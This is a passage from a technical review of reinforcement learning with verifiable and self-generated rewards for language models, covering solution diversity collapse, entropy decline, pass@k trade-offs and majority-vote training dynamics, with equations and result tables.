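d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, looked for this effect in language models. Their benchmark has five kinds of task, including graph colouring and Python programming, and its checking program reports which solution an answer represents as well as whether it is correct. They measured the chance that two correct answers to a problem represent different solutions. This chance does not automatically rise with accuracy, as the number of distinct correct answers in a sample does. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on each kind of task, and the measure fell in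 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python tasks the model at first solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with a GRPO variant, the number was as low as 22.

They also deliberately broke the feedback loop by storing one example of each correct solution found during training and training the model on all the stored examples equally often. A solution found once therefore gets as much practice as one found a thousand times. Across three models and all five kinds of task, this raised both accuracy and the variety of correct solutions compared with the same training without the stored examples. The extra practice on correct examples may account for some of the gain in accuracy, but the gain in variety is what we would expect from breaking the feedback loop.

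### Rewarded tokens and the fall in entropy

The same process operates on individual tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) derives how one sampled token changes the scores of the whole vocabulary. If we ignore clipping and the correction for slightly outdated samples, the update pushes the score of a sampled token with probability π and advantage A by (1 − π)A, and the score of every other token v by −π(v)A.

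A positive advantage thus raises the probability of the sampled token and lowers that of all the others. Most sampled tokens were already likely, so these updates usually make likely tokens even more likely, and entropy falls. A negative advantage does the reverse, usually moving probability from a likely token to the alternatives. The derivation uses only the sign and size of the advantage, so a wrong answer with a positive advantage concentrates the distribution in the same way as a correct one.

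To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with all tokens, once without the tokens that had negative advantages, and once without those that had positive advantages. The mathematics figures are averages over five benchmarks, and the last column is the average of one coding and one instruction-following benchmark. All figures except entropy are percentages.

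| Tokens used in training | Final entropy | pass@1, mathematics | pass@64, mathematics | pass@64, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 20.4 | 68.4 | 55.3 |
| All | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 | 52.5 |
| Only non-negative advantages | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 | 52.5 |
| Only non-positive advantages | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 | 44.3 |

The two restricted runs reached almost the same single-attempt accuracy in mathematics, but their final entropies differ by a factor of about 60. This is good evidence that rewarded tokens drive the fall in entropy. Training on positive advantages alone also left pass@64 in mathematics slightly below its starting value. However, higher entropy did not always come with higher pass@64. The high-entropy run had by far the lowest pass@64 outside mathematics, and ordinary GRPO raised pass@64 in mathematics while its entropy fell almost to zero.

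### Training on problems the model already solves

If the loop keeps narrowing the model, it matters whether each further step still buys anything. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that for pass@k at large k most steps do not. They start from the derivative of pass@k for one problem:

d/dp [1 − (1 − p)^k] = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

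For k = 256, the derivative of pass@k with respect to p is 256 at p = 0 and about 4 × 10⁻¹³ at p = 1/8. One correct rollout out of eight suggests a success rate of 1/8, and at that rate 256 attempts will almost certainly include a correct one. Only problems with no correct rollout therefore seem to leave room for improvement in pass@256. They call updates on all other problems overtraining, because these updates concentrate the model's probability on fewer solutions without enabling it to solve more problems.

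Their main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs (passes through the training set), with eight rollouts per problem. The share of problems with seven or eight correct rollouts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later training went into problems that the model already solved reliably. These are the averages over Minerva and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems:

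| | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.5% | 79.7% |
| Epoch 5 | 37.3% | 75.2% |
| Epoch 20 | 37.7% | 70.6% |

Over the last 15 epochs, pass@256 fell by 4.6 points and pass@1 rose by only 0.4, which is a strong case for stopping early. But about half of the total loss in pass@256, 4.5 points, came in the first five epochs, which also produced nearly all the gain in pass@1.

They then did separate training runs, each using updates only from problems with a given number of correct rollouts out of eight (zero, one, four or eight). Updates from problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two hard benchmarks. Updates from problems with more correct rollouts lowered it, and the drop was larger at higher success rates.

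This comparison changes both the difficulty of the problems and the sign of the advantages. Standard GRPO gives zero advantage to a group whose answers are all wrong, so the run on unsolved problems needed a different rule, which gave every wrong rollout a negative advantage. Its updates only pushed the model away from sampled wrong answers, while those in the run on fully solved problems only reinforced correct ones. The pattern therefore fits the argument about saturated problems and the finding of Jin, Gao and colleagues about positive advantages equally well. Each result also comes from a single training run at one model size.

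A problem with a success rate of p = 0.005 produces at least one correct rollout in about 4% of groups of eight. Its pass@256 is only about 0.72, so it still has plenty of room for improvement when that correct rollout appears. This contradicts the claim by Yuan and colleagues that any success rate high enough to produce one success in eight makes pass@256 indistinguishable from 1. Their argument treats one success in eight as a success rate of 1/8.

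Such cases are probably a minority. In a more careful calculation, they assume that all success rates are equally likely beforehand and average the derivative over the rates compatible with the observed rollouts. The result is 8.73 for a problem with no success, 0.27 for one success and less than 0.01 for two or more. On the same assumption, a problem with one success has an expected pass@256 of 99.9%. Very hard problems may be more common than this assumption implies. If a success rate between 0.1% and 1% were as likely as one between 1% and 10%, and so on for each tenfold range, the expected value would still be 97%. One success therefore makes saturation likely, but not certain, for any given problem.

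Saturation also explains only why pass@k fails to improve, not why it declines. A problem's success rate could fall from p = 0.125 to p = 0.03 and its pass@256 would still be above 99.9%. For the model to usually miss the problem in 256 samples, p has to fall much further, and the derivative does not explain why it would.

### Which problems drop out of reach

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, attributes the losses to what he calls boundary problems, for which the model has a correct path that is not its dominant one. He defines these as problems that the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but with a pass@256 above 0.4, so its success rate per attempt, p, is between about 0.2% and 10%.

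When each rollout has a p = 1% chance of being correct, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct rollout and so give no update. Meanwhile, updates on other problems make the model's output less varied, so the rare correct path can vanish before the algorithm has sampled it often enough to reinforce it. In a formal model, Zhou assumes, without deriving it from GRPO, that training settles on the correct path if p starts above some threshold and on a wrong one otherwise, and works out what this would imply for pass@k.

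He trained Qwen2.5-7B on the olympiad-level Omni-MATH problems, with three random seeds. On the test set, average pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 25.1%, while pass@256 barely changed, from 69.1% to 68.3%. On the boundary problems in a separate set of 3,000, however, pass@256 fell by 39 points. A variant of the training kept the model close to the base model's behaviour on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Its test-set scores were higher than those from the original training, with a pass@1 of 29.0% and a pass@256 of 73.0%. In a single further run, stopping at step 300 instead of 1,000 gave the same pass@1 as full training, and pass@256 on the boundary problems fell by 16 points instead of 39, which is consistent with the case for stopping early.

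The study covers one model family and two mathematics benchmarks, and its counts are hard to reconcile, with an average of 654 lost problems among the boundary problems but only 201 among all problems. The choice of pass@256 also accounts for some of the pattern. An easy problem can lose most of its success rate without affecting pass@256, and a problem the model could barely solve starts with a pass@256 too low to fall much, so large falls could hardly appear outside the boundary group.

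A low starting success rate also does not determine whether a model will solve a problem more or less often after training. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, compared published models with their starting models on 1,060 competition problems, using 128 attempts at each. On two AIME problems, the starting model was correct in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

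According to Yang, the outcome depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If they are scattered, a correct path can become more likely than any of them, but a single popular wrong answer can absorb the probability instead. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters each stopped solving 33 problems, about 3% of the set. On those problems, one wrong answer made up 51% to 58% of their output, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that they still solved. In about half the cases, that answer was already the starting model's most common mistake.

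Some of these losses are sampling noise. Of the 27 problems that the starting model had solved exactly once, one trained model never solved 59% and the other never solved 44%. A model whose success rate on a problem stayed at 1/128 would fail all of its next 128 attempts 37% of the time. The gains are harder to explain by chance, because success rates on the problems still solved rose by a median factor of seven.

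On nine of the problems where the model failed most persistently, Yang gave it up to the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution. Even with all 4,096, only 17% of attempts succeeded. In long mathematical arguments, training can evidently reinforce wrong reasoning well past the opening steps.

### Gains hidden by losses

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes the fall in pass@k at large k as polarization, in which training pushes the success rate on some problems towards 100% and lowers it on others. Average pass@k therefore shows only the net change. In the 20-epoch run by Yuan and colleagues, the base model had solved 711 of 976 held-out problems within 256 attempts. The trained model failed on 152 of these and solved 38 of the 265 that the base model had missed, so pass@256 over the whole set fell by 11.7 points.

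So such a fall cannot establish that training added nothing new, but the 38 gains are weak evidence that it did. The trained model solved 21 of them exactly once in 256 attempts, which could easily be luck. It solved only three at least five times, the point at which an unchanged success rate becomes an unlikely explanation (a probability of about 3%). The losses are better supported, since the base model had solved 32 of the 152 lost problems at least five times.

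The drop in pass@k at large k may also be uncertain. Yang retested nine published models to see whether each beat its starting model at small k and trailed it at large k, with both differences larger than sampling error. Only one did, narrowly, and none did after correction for the number of tests. The nine included four of the models that Yue and colleagues had used in their comparison. All four visibly fell behind their starting models, but three of those drops were within sampling error. However, a test with 1,000 problems often misses a real loss when the difference depends on a few per cent of them.

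Limits on response length can also hide a loss. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one starting model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts and its trained version in 12.2%, and the trained version scored higher at every k tested. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the trained version scored lower than the starting model at large k, and the difference was statistically supported.

Yang's controlled experiment gives firmer evidence of a small loss. Four GRPO runs from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B led the starting model at first but fell behind it at around 200 attempts per problem. At 4,096 attempts, they solved 10 to 17 fewer of the 3,000 problems. The combination of early lead and later loss was statistically clear in one of the four runs. In a smaller test with 256 attempts per problem, the average number of different final answers fell much further, from 18.2 to between 4.0 and 4.4. A model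 trained on worked solutions instead of with GRPO solved 24 more problems than its starting model at 4,096 attempts.

Reinforcement learning on correct-answer rewards need not lower pass@k when it follows such examples. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave five models a few worked solutions from a teacher, chosen for problems at or just beyond the limit of what each model could solve in 256 attempts, and then trained them with ordinary GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above that of the starting models, while GRPO without the teacher left it 0.5 points below. The new solutions came from the teacher, so the result does not show that models trained on correct-answer rewards can discover them unaided.

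## The view that self-generated rewards can only sharpen a model and end in collapse

With correct labels, the feedback loop reinforces the model's most common correct solution, whereas a majority-vote reward reinforces its most common answer, even if that answer is wrong. He et al. base the strongest case against self-generated rewards on this difference. They argue that such rewards can only sharpen a model, moving probability onto outputs that were already likely. Accuracy rises while those outputs tend to be right, but eventually falls with continued training.

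### The odds of the majority answer

He and colleagues describe training as a series of rounds. In each round, the algorithm samples rollouts from the current model and takes the vote. It then looks for the model that earns the most reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the current one. As with correct labels, the solution multiplies the probability of every rewarded rollout, here those with the majority answer, by e^(1/β) and then rescales all probabilities to a total of 1. If the majority answer has total probability p before the round, its probability afterwards is

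p′ = p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

This is simpler in terms of odds, the ratio of p to 1 − p:

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Each round multiplies the odds of the majority answer by the same factor, and correctness appears nowhere in the formula.

Suppose β = 1, so the factor is about 2.72. On some problem, the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time. The remaining 30% of its attempts give many different wrong answers.

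| Ideal rounds | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.084 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.035 | 0.43 |

The correct answer keeps half of the probability that is not on the majority answer, and that remainder shrinks quickly. After five rounds, pass@16 is about 0.08. With correct labels and the same β, three rounds would have raised the correct answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.90.

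### The convergence theorem

A real training step covers only part of the distance to the ideal model, so He et al. write the actual change in p as a fraction η of the ideal change, with η between 0 and 1. They prove that p still converges to 1, which means the model ends up giving the starting model's majority answer every time. Once the remaining distance is small, it shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. If every step were ideal, that factor would be e^(−1/β), or 0.37 in the example.

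The theorem assumes that the majority answer never changes during training and that every step raises its probability. The second assumption, as stated, is too weak to guarantee collapse. A probability that goes from 0.40 to 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on rises at every step but never passes 0.60. The proof uses a stronger condition, that η never drops below some fixed positive number.

He et al. checked both assumptions by training on four problems from MATH-500, one at a time. At the first step, the most common answer to each problem made up between 7% and 15% of the rollouts. Its share rose in each of the first ten steps and was between 98.5% and 99.8% by step 50. It remained the most common answer throughout.

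These runs used 1,024 rollouts per problem, while the main experiments used eight, which makes the vote much less stable. In the example above, if none of the scattered answers ever wins, the correct answer beats the 40% answer outright in about 29% of groups of eight. That falls to about 22% with 32 rollouts and to less than one in 10,000 with 1,024. When the correct answer wins a vote, training rewards it, so a few lucky votes early on can make it the majority answer, though unlucky votes can just as easily overturn a correct majority. With eight rollouts, the theorem therefore describes only a tendency, which is strong when one answer has a clear lead and weak when two are close.

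The theorem also uses a different penalty from most training software. Its penalty measures drift from the model at the start of each round, so the majority answer's odds are multiplied by e^(1/β) every round, without limit. Training software usually measures drift from the original model throughout. If the majority answer stays the same, the ideal solution then multiplies its odds by e^(1/β) only once in total. With β = 1, the wrong answer's probability would stop at 0.64, and pass@16 would stay at 0.96.

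In practice the penalty is far too weak to have this effect. When He and colleagues added one with β = 0.005 to majority-vote training, it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps. At that value the formula allows the odds to grow by a factor of e^200, or about 10^87, so the penalty would hardly have restrained the model. He and colleagues suggest instead that the reward and the penalty pull in opposite directions and make training erratic. Their default setting has no penalty, so the speed of sharpening depends on the size of the training steps.

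### What the limit implies for pass@k

In the theorem's limit, the model solves a problem either on every attempt or on none, so pass@k is the same for every k and equals the starting model's majority accuracy. He et al. do not state this consequence explicitly. In the earlier two-problem example, the success rates of 50% and 2% become 100% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 0.26 to 0.50, and pass@64 falls from 0.86 to 0.50.

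Majority voting is usually more accurate than a single attempt, so by the theorem, training should usually raise pass@1 as it narrows the model's answers. The theorem predicts a fall in accuracy only when the model's majority answers are right less often than its single attempts. This would happen if every problem resembled the 40%-against-30% case, where single-attempt accuracy is 30% and majority accuracy is zero. For most models and problem sets, the theorem by itself does not explain a fall towards zero.

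If the majority answers never changed, training also could not raise accuracy above the starting model's majority accuracy. To test this, He and colleagues used majority votes to train two models directly on a set of competition problems, then compared the trained models' single-attempt accuracy with the starting models' majority accuracy over 1,024 samples.

| Model | Majority accuracy before training | Single-attempt accuracy after training |
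|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8% | 68.1% |

Both models finished above the supposed ceiling, by 11.6 and 17.3 points, so the most common answer must have changed from wrong to right on many problems. This result, from the same paper that proves the theorem, is the clearest evidence against the theorem as a description of whole training runs. The theorem treats each problem separately, but a real model uses the same parameters for all problems, so training on one can change the most common answer on another. A rival view, that errors in the votes partly cancel across problems, can explain such gains more easily.

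The same figures don't establish He and colleagues' conclusion that training enabled the models to solve a broader range of problems. An answer can lose the vote and still turn up regularly among 1,024 samples, so training may only have made such answers more common. Finding out would require comparing pass@k before and after training.

### Answers and methods

As with correct labels, the ideal update leaves the ratio between the probabilities of two rewarded solutions unchanged. The theorem therefore explains how a model loses answers, but it doesn't account for the loss of different methods for reaching the same answer.

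A model trained on majority votes will probably still lose solution methods, through the same feedback loop as a model trained on correct labels. Sinha and colleagues' equation for two equally rewarded solutions holds whether or not the rewarded answer is correct. With majority votes, P is the total probability of the majority answer.

Certainty rewards are different because they do distinguish between two routes to the same answer. For the trajectory reward, He and colleagues derive the ideal model after one round as

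π′(y | x) ∝ π(y | x)^(1 + 1/(β|y|))

where π is the current model and |y| is the length of the solution. This is sharpening in its plainest form, since raising probabilities to a power above 1 makes likely solutions more likely relative to the rest. For solutions of 1,000 tokens and β = 0.005, the power is 1.2. A four-to-one ratio between two methods becomes about 5.3 to one after a single ideal round and more than 5,000 to one after ten. Under this reward, a method can disappear even when every solution is correct and the algorithm samples all of them.

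He and colleagues extend the theorem to most other self-generated rewards by writing each one as a function of the cross-entropy between the model's distribution and a reference distribution. They argue, in what they call a sketch, that the same loop operates for rewards that always rank a more probable output higher. The argument does not cover self-certainty, which can give a high score to an improbable output.

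### Runs with majority votes

The main evidence for collapse comes from matched runs of Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the 17,000 *DAPO* problems. The model trained on majority votes at first kept pace with the one trained on correct labels, then fell behind. As its rollouts came to agree more, a smaller share of them received the reward that a correct label would have given. Its entropy also dropped faster than with correct labels. The odds formula predicts this for problems where the majority answer is wrong, and a model this weak has many such problems. Neither run scored much above 10% on AIME 2024.

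He and colleagues tested whether a better configuration would prevent the decline. They used five self-generated rewards and varied the sampling temperature, the number of rollouts, the drift penalty and the mini-batch size one at a time. With a smaller mini-batch, the algorithm makes more updates before it samples new rollouts, so the model that produced the rollouts becomes increasingly outdated. With majority votes, the smallest mini-batch, which meant 64 updates per batch of rollouts, caused collapse within 20 steps. The largest, which meant one update per batch, was the most stable. A sampling temperature of 1.2 kept training stable for longer than 1.0 but lowered the peak accuracy, while 0.6 and 0.8 sharpened the model too quickly.

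Drawing more rollouts per problem made training collapse sooner. Runs with 32 rollouts collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the whole pass through the data. More samples make the vote a better estimate of the model's most common answer, which may not be the correct one. A less common correct answer is then less likely to win by chance, and training comes closer to the conditions of the theorem.

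He et al. then combined the most stable settings and trained for longer. Accuracy still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data. They conclude that tuning affects only the timing of collapse, and that lasting improvement needs a reward that does not depend on the model's own confidence, such as a separate check of each finished solution.

The paper calls this collapse "inevitable", which is stronger than its results support. Training with the self-certainty reward stayed stable at every number of rollouts tested, though it improved accuracy very little. With majority-vote rewards, the share of correct rewards stayed above 80% throughout training for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but fell almost to zero by step 200 for the corresponding base model. Both the self-certainty runs and the distilled model could have collapsed with more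 training. The distilled model's result fits the broader argument that the outcome depends on how often the model's confident answers are right at the start.

### Sharpening on single problems

Training on one problem at a time comes closest to the theorem's setting. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, for 100 passes each, using the trajectory reward and eight rollouts. They tracked the greedy answer, which the model gives when it always picks the most probable token. In 22 of the 25 runs, the greedy answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model became more confident in it. In the other three, it changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

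Two of those three cases improved even though the greedy answer was wrong at first. In both, the highest-reward rollout was usually correct. In the third case, which got worse, the highest-reward rollout alternated between correct and wrong. Self-generated rewards can therefore correct an error, but only if the model is already most confident in its correct attempts.

In another experiment, He and colleagues examined how training on one problem affects others. They chose six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong, trained a separate copy of the model on each, and tested all six copies on two other problems. Every copy became more confident in wrong solutions to its own problem but learned to answer both test problems correctly. The test problems were the two that had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually easy to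 correct. Even so, the result shows that sharpening on one problem can raise accuracy on another.

### The same answer to every problem

Earlier work had already found that training on majority votes can collapse, with an end state that the theorem does not predict. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, with 32 rollouts per problem and a very weak drift penalty. On MATH and past AIME problems, training on majority votes reached about the same peak accuracy on held-out competitions as training on correct labels. On the harder *DAPO* problems, accuracy with majority votes roughly doubled, peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on correct labels kept improving accuracy slowly. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on *DAPO* but stayed stable on MATH.

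After 1,200 steps on the *DAPO* problems, the 7-billion-parameter model gave the answer 1 to every problem, along with incoherent text. By the theorem, it should have settled on the answer that was most common for each problem at the start. Both outcomes earn the maximum reward, because the vote compares rollouts only with others for the same problem. Giving the same answer every time is a much simpler rule to learn, and Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model drifts towards it when the problems are hard.

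Sharpening also does not necessarily make the whole output predictable. Shafayat and colleagues describe the incoherent text as essentially random, with very high entropy. The majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so it does not directly reward the model for keeping the rest of the text coherent or predictable.

One of their comparisons tests the theorem's first assumption, that the majority answer never changes during training. They took majority votes from the starting model once and used them as labels throughout training. If the assumption held, these stored votes would match the fresh votes taken during ordinary training, and the two runs should behave alike. With stored votes, training stayed stable and reached an accuracy comparable to the best from fresh votes. Stored votes contain as many errors as fresh votes do at the start, so those errors alone cannot explain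 the collapse. The more likely cause is that fresh votes change with the model, which lets it move towards answers that are easy to agree on.

He and colleagues also ran an experiment with fixed rewards, sampling eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems and making 1,024 updates without sampling again. Accuracy fell to zero on all three competition sets. They take the experiment as confirmation of the formula for the ideal model, since the majority-vote reward reached its maximum. But the formula doesn't explain why accuracy fell to zero on problems outside the training set. The experiment also fixed the rollouts, not just the votes, and reusing old rollouts had already caused rapid collapse in the mini-batch tests.

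Shafayat and colleagues found that the difficulty of the problems also affects whether training collapses. They kept the easiest third of the *DAPO* problems, chosen either by the starting model's accuracy or, without labels, by how often its rollouts agreed. With either selection, the model did not collapse over three passes and reached accuracy close to that of training with correct labels on the full set. Agreement among the rollouts quickly rose to about 90%, which left few disagreements for the reward to act on. This supports the claim of He and colleagues that self-generated rewards work where confidence and correctness are correlated. However, both groups may have found only problems on which collapse takes longer.

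### How certainty rewards fail

The form that sharpening takes depends on how a model can raise its reward. In the comparison by He and colleagues, models trained on majority votes or self-certainty declined most slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution made responses too short. That probability is the product of the token probabilities, so if each token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token response scores about 200 times as high as a 100-token one. The token-entropy and trajectory rewards average over tokens instead, which removes this advantage but leads to the repetitive padding already mentioned.

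These failures have little to do with the starting model's preferred answers, since a model can become brief or repetitive on a problem where its most common answer was right. They support the prediction that self-generated rewards eventually diverge from accuracy, but they are weak evidence that this happens because the model's most common answers were wrong at the start.

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three certainty rewards: self-certainty, token entropy and the trajectory reward. They trained several Qwen models on 7,500 MATH problems in batches of 128. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps, less than half a pass through the data, and then fell, in some cases below its starting level. Qwen2.5-Math, which had extensive mathematical pretraining, however, kept improving.

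Their breakdown of Qwen2.5-3B's answers to the 500 problems of MATH-500 suggests that the early gain was mostly a matter of format.

| Training step | Wrong format | Correct answer in the right format | Correct answer in any format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 3 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 2 | 261 | 261 |

Under the usual scoring, which requires the right format, the model gained 28 correct answers in the first 20 steps. When format is ignored, it gained none in those steps and lost about 30 over the next 20. Zhang and colleagues report 235 correct answers at the end, but their separate counts add up to 261, and they appear to have swapped the totals for right and wrong answers. The number of correct answers did fall, but by about half as much as they state.

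The researchers attribute the later drop in accuracy to overconfidence. Words such as "but", "wait" and "because" often come at points where the model could continue in several ways, so a reward for low entropy discourages them. During training with self-certainty, the frequency of such words fell by more than half in Qwen2.5-3B and by about a third in Qwen3-1.7B. Using fewer of them might help at first, because the model reaches an answer before hitting its length limit, and hurt later, because it stops reconsidering mistakes. The counts are consistent with this explanation, but the researchers did not restore the words to see whether accuracy recovered.

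Zhang and colleagues also mixed the parameters of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version in various proportions and trained each mixture with self-certainty as the reward. Mixtures that started with an entropy of about 0.49 or more improved noticeably, while those that started at 0.44 or less hardly improved. This fits the sharpening view, since a model that is already confident has little left to sharpen. It fits the format explanation equally well, because instruction-tuned models already follow the required format.

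### Small training sets

In experiments by He and colleagues, training did not collapse when the training set was small enough. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with majority votes on random subsets of the *DAPO* problems, always for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Training stayed stable on subsets of 32 and 128 problems but collapsed on subsets of 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384. Three repetitions with different random seeds gave the same results for 32 and 512 problems. The threshold for this model and this number of steps therefore lies between 128 and 512 problems.

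On the smallest subset, the rollouts soon agreed almost completely, as the theorem predicts, but accuracy did not fall as it had on larger subsets. He et al. propose that the model memorizes answers to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that after 600 steps the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, measured on the training problems, was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

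Shafayat and colleagues saw the same stability when they trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and offered a simpler explanation. Once all rollouts for a problem agree, that problem produces no update. With only 30 problems, the rollouts soon agree on all of them and training in effect stops. On a large set, the rollouts still disagree on new problems, so training keeps pushing them toward agreement. New problems can't be the whole explanation, however, because the 512-problem runs went through their data about 37 times and still collapsed.

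A small training set kept the model from getting worse on other problems even when nearly all of its majority votes were wrong. He et al. selected 32 problems on which the starting model's most common answer was incorrect and made up more than 40% of its samples. After 100 steps of majority-vote training, none of the votes on these problems was correct, as the theorem predicts, and agreement among the rollouts kept rising. Accuracy still improved on problems outside the training set, from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, another school competition.

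They recommend self-generated rewards mainly for test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled problems it has to solve. With majority-vote training, accuracy on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 rose and then levelled off, and accuracy on AIME 2024 also rose. This lack of collapse does not show that the model's answers stayed varied. If all its rollouts agree on each of the 40 problems, its pass@k on them is no higher than its pass@1.

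## The view that majority votes steer training almost as correct labels do

Zuo and colleagues, who introduced training on majority votes, found that it raised a model's accuracy above the majority-vote accuracy it started with, and He and colleagues later found the same. Training could not produce such gains if it only sharpened the answers the model already preferred. Wilson and colleagues explain them by the way each training step combines a batch of many problems into one change to the model. They argue that the errors in the votes mostly cancel when the problems are combined, leaving nearly the same change that correct labels would have made.

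### Gains beyond the starting majority

Zuo and colleagues trained and tested models on one benchmark at a time. These are the single-attempt accuracies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% |
| AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 29.1% | 27.7% |

Before training, a majority vote over 64 of the model's samples was 66.4% accurate on MATH-500. After training, a single attempt was more accurate than that, and majority accuracy rose to 85.2%. Training on the true answers to the same 500 problems produced almost the same accuracy curve. Models trained on one benchmark also improved on the others.

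Their explanation starts from the fact that a wrong label can still produce correct rewards. When training on AIME 2024 began, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of problems, but 92% of rewards matched those the true answer would have given. The model's wrong answers varied so much that most differed from the wrong majority answer and correctly received no reward.

That 92% overstates the quality of the signal. Suppose 3 of 16 rollouts share a wrong answer and the other 13 each give a different wrong answer. The vote assigns 13 of the 16 rewards correctly, but GRPO gives the three matching rollouts an advantage of about +2.1 each, so this problem reinforces only a wrong answer. Scattered errors explain why most rewards are correct, but not why rewarding wrong rollouts does so little damage.

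Some of the gain may also have little to do with votes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct labels. The model could reconstruct more than half of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, which suggests that it had seen them in pretraining. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36.3% of the medium ones. Training on the easiest problems cut its average response from 2,339 tokens to 624, so it had probably failed many of them because its responses were too long and unfocused. Llama-3.1-8B, which could reconstruct under 4% of the problems, still gained 15 points on MATH-500 from training on votes.

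### One change for the whole batch

Wilson and colleagues measured how much of the change in a model's output on one problem comes from that problem's own gradient. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a problem's own gradient changed the model's output on that problem less than twice as much as a step along another problem's gradient. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, the problem's own gradient produced 0.09% to 0.38% of the total change for two Qwen3 models, and it produced 0.83% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with 64 problems.

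These percentages understate a problem's own influence because the measure of change grows with the square of the step length. In the data, a step ten times as long produced about a hundred times as much measured change. Taking square roots puts the contribution of a problem's own gradient at 3% to 9% of the movement. This share is still small, but it could add up if training returns to the same problem many times.

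Updates from other problems can therefore outweigh a problem's own wrong vote. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 of the problems that had both correct and incorrect rollouts. By a first-order estimate, the majority-vote update would still raise the chance of a correct answer on 82% of those 76. Wilson and colleagues also computed the cosine between the update and the direction that would most improve the model's performance on each problem (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated directions). The other problems contributed 0.075 to this cosine, and the problem's own wrong vote contributed 0.007. With correct labels, the other problems would have contributed 0.074.

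### When errors cancel

To find out when such errors matter, Wilson and colleagues split the majority-vote update into a part along the correct-label update and a part at right angles to it:

G_vote = (1 − β) G_label + E⊥

The coefficient β is the shrinkage, the fraction of the correct-label update that the votes fail to deliver. It acts like a lower learning rate, and optimizers that rescale each step by the recent size of the gradients largely compensate for it. The remainder, E⊥, is the misdirection, which changes where the model goes. If R⊥ is the length of E⊥ divided by the length of G_label, then

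cos(G_vote, G_label) = (1 − β) / √((1 − β)² + R⊥²)

In a batch of B problems, of which a fraction ε have a wrong majority answer, the size of the misdirection is given by

R⊥² = ε · (s_e² / s_g²) · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g)

Here s_g is the typical length of one problem's correct-label gradient, and s_e is the typical length of the gradient error caused by one wrong vote. The coherence ρ_g measures how closely the gradients of different problems align on average, and ρ_e does the same for the errors. A coherence of zero means the directions are unrelated.

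Vectors with unrelated directions partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number, whereas the sum of vectors with a shared component eventually grows in proportion to their number. Therefore, if ρ_e is zero, misdirection vanishes once B is much larger than 1/ρ_g, however many votes are wrong. If ρ_e is positive, R⊥ settles at ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g), and a larger batch cannot reduce it.

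Suppose that 40% of majority answers are wrong, s_e equals s_g, ρ_g is 0.02 and there is no shrinkage. The formula then gives these angles between the two updates:

| Problems per batch | Unrelated errors (ρ_e = 0) | Errors as coherent as the signal (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29° | 30° |
| 256 | 14° | 24° |
| 4,096 | 4° | 22° |

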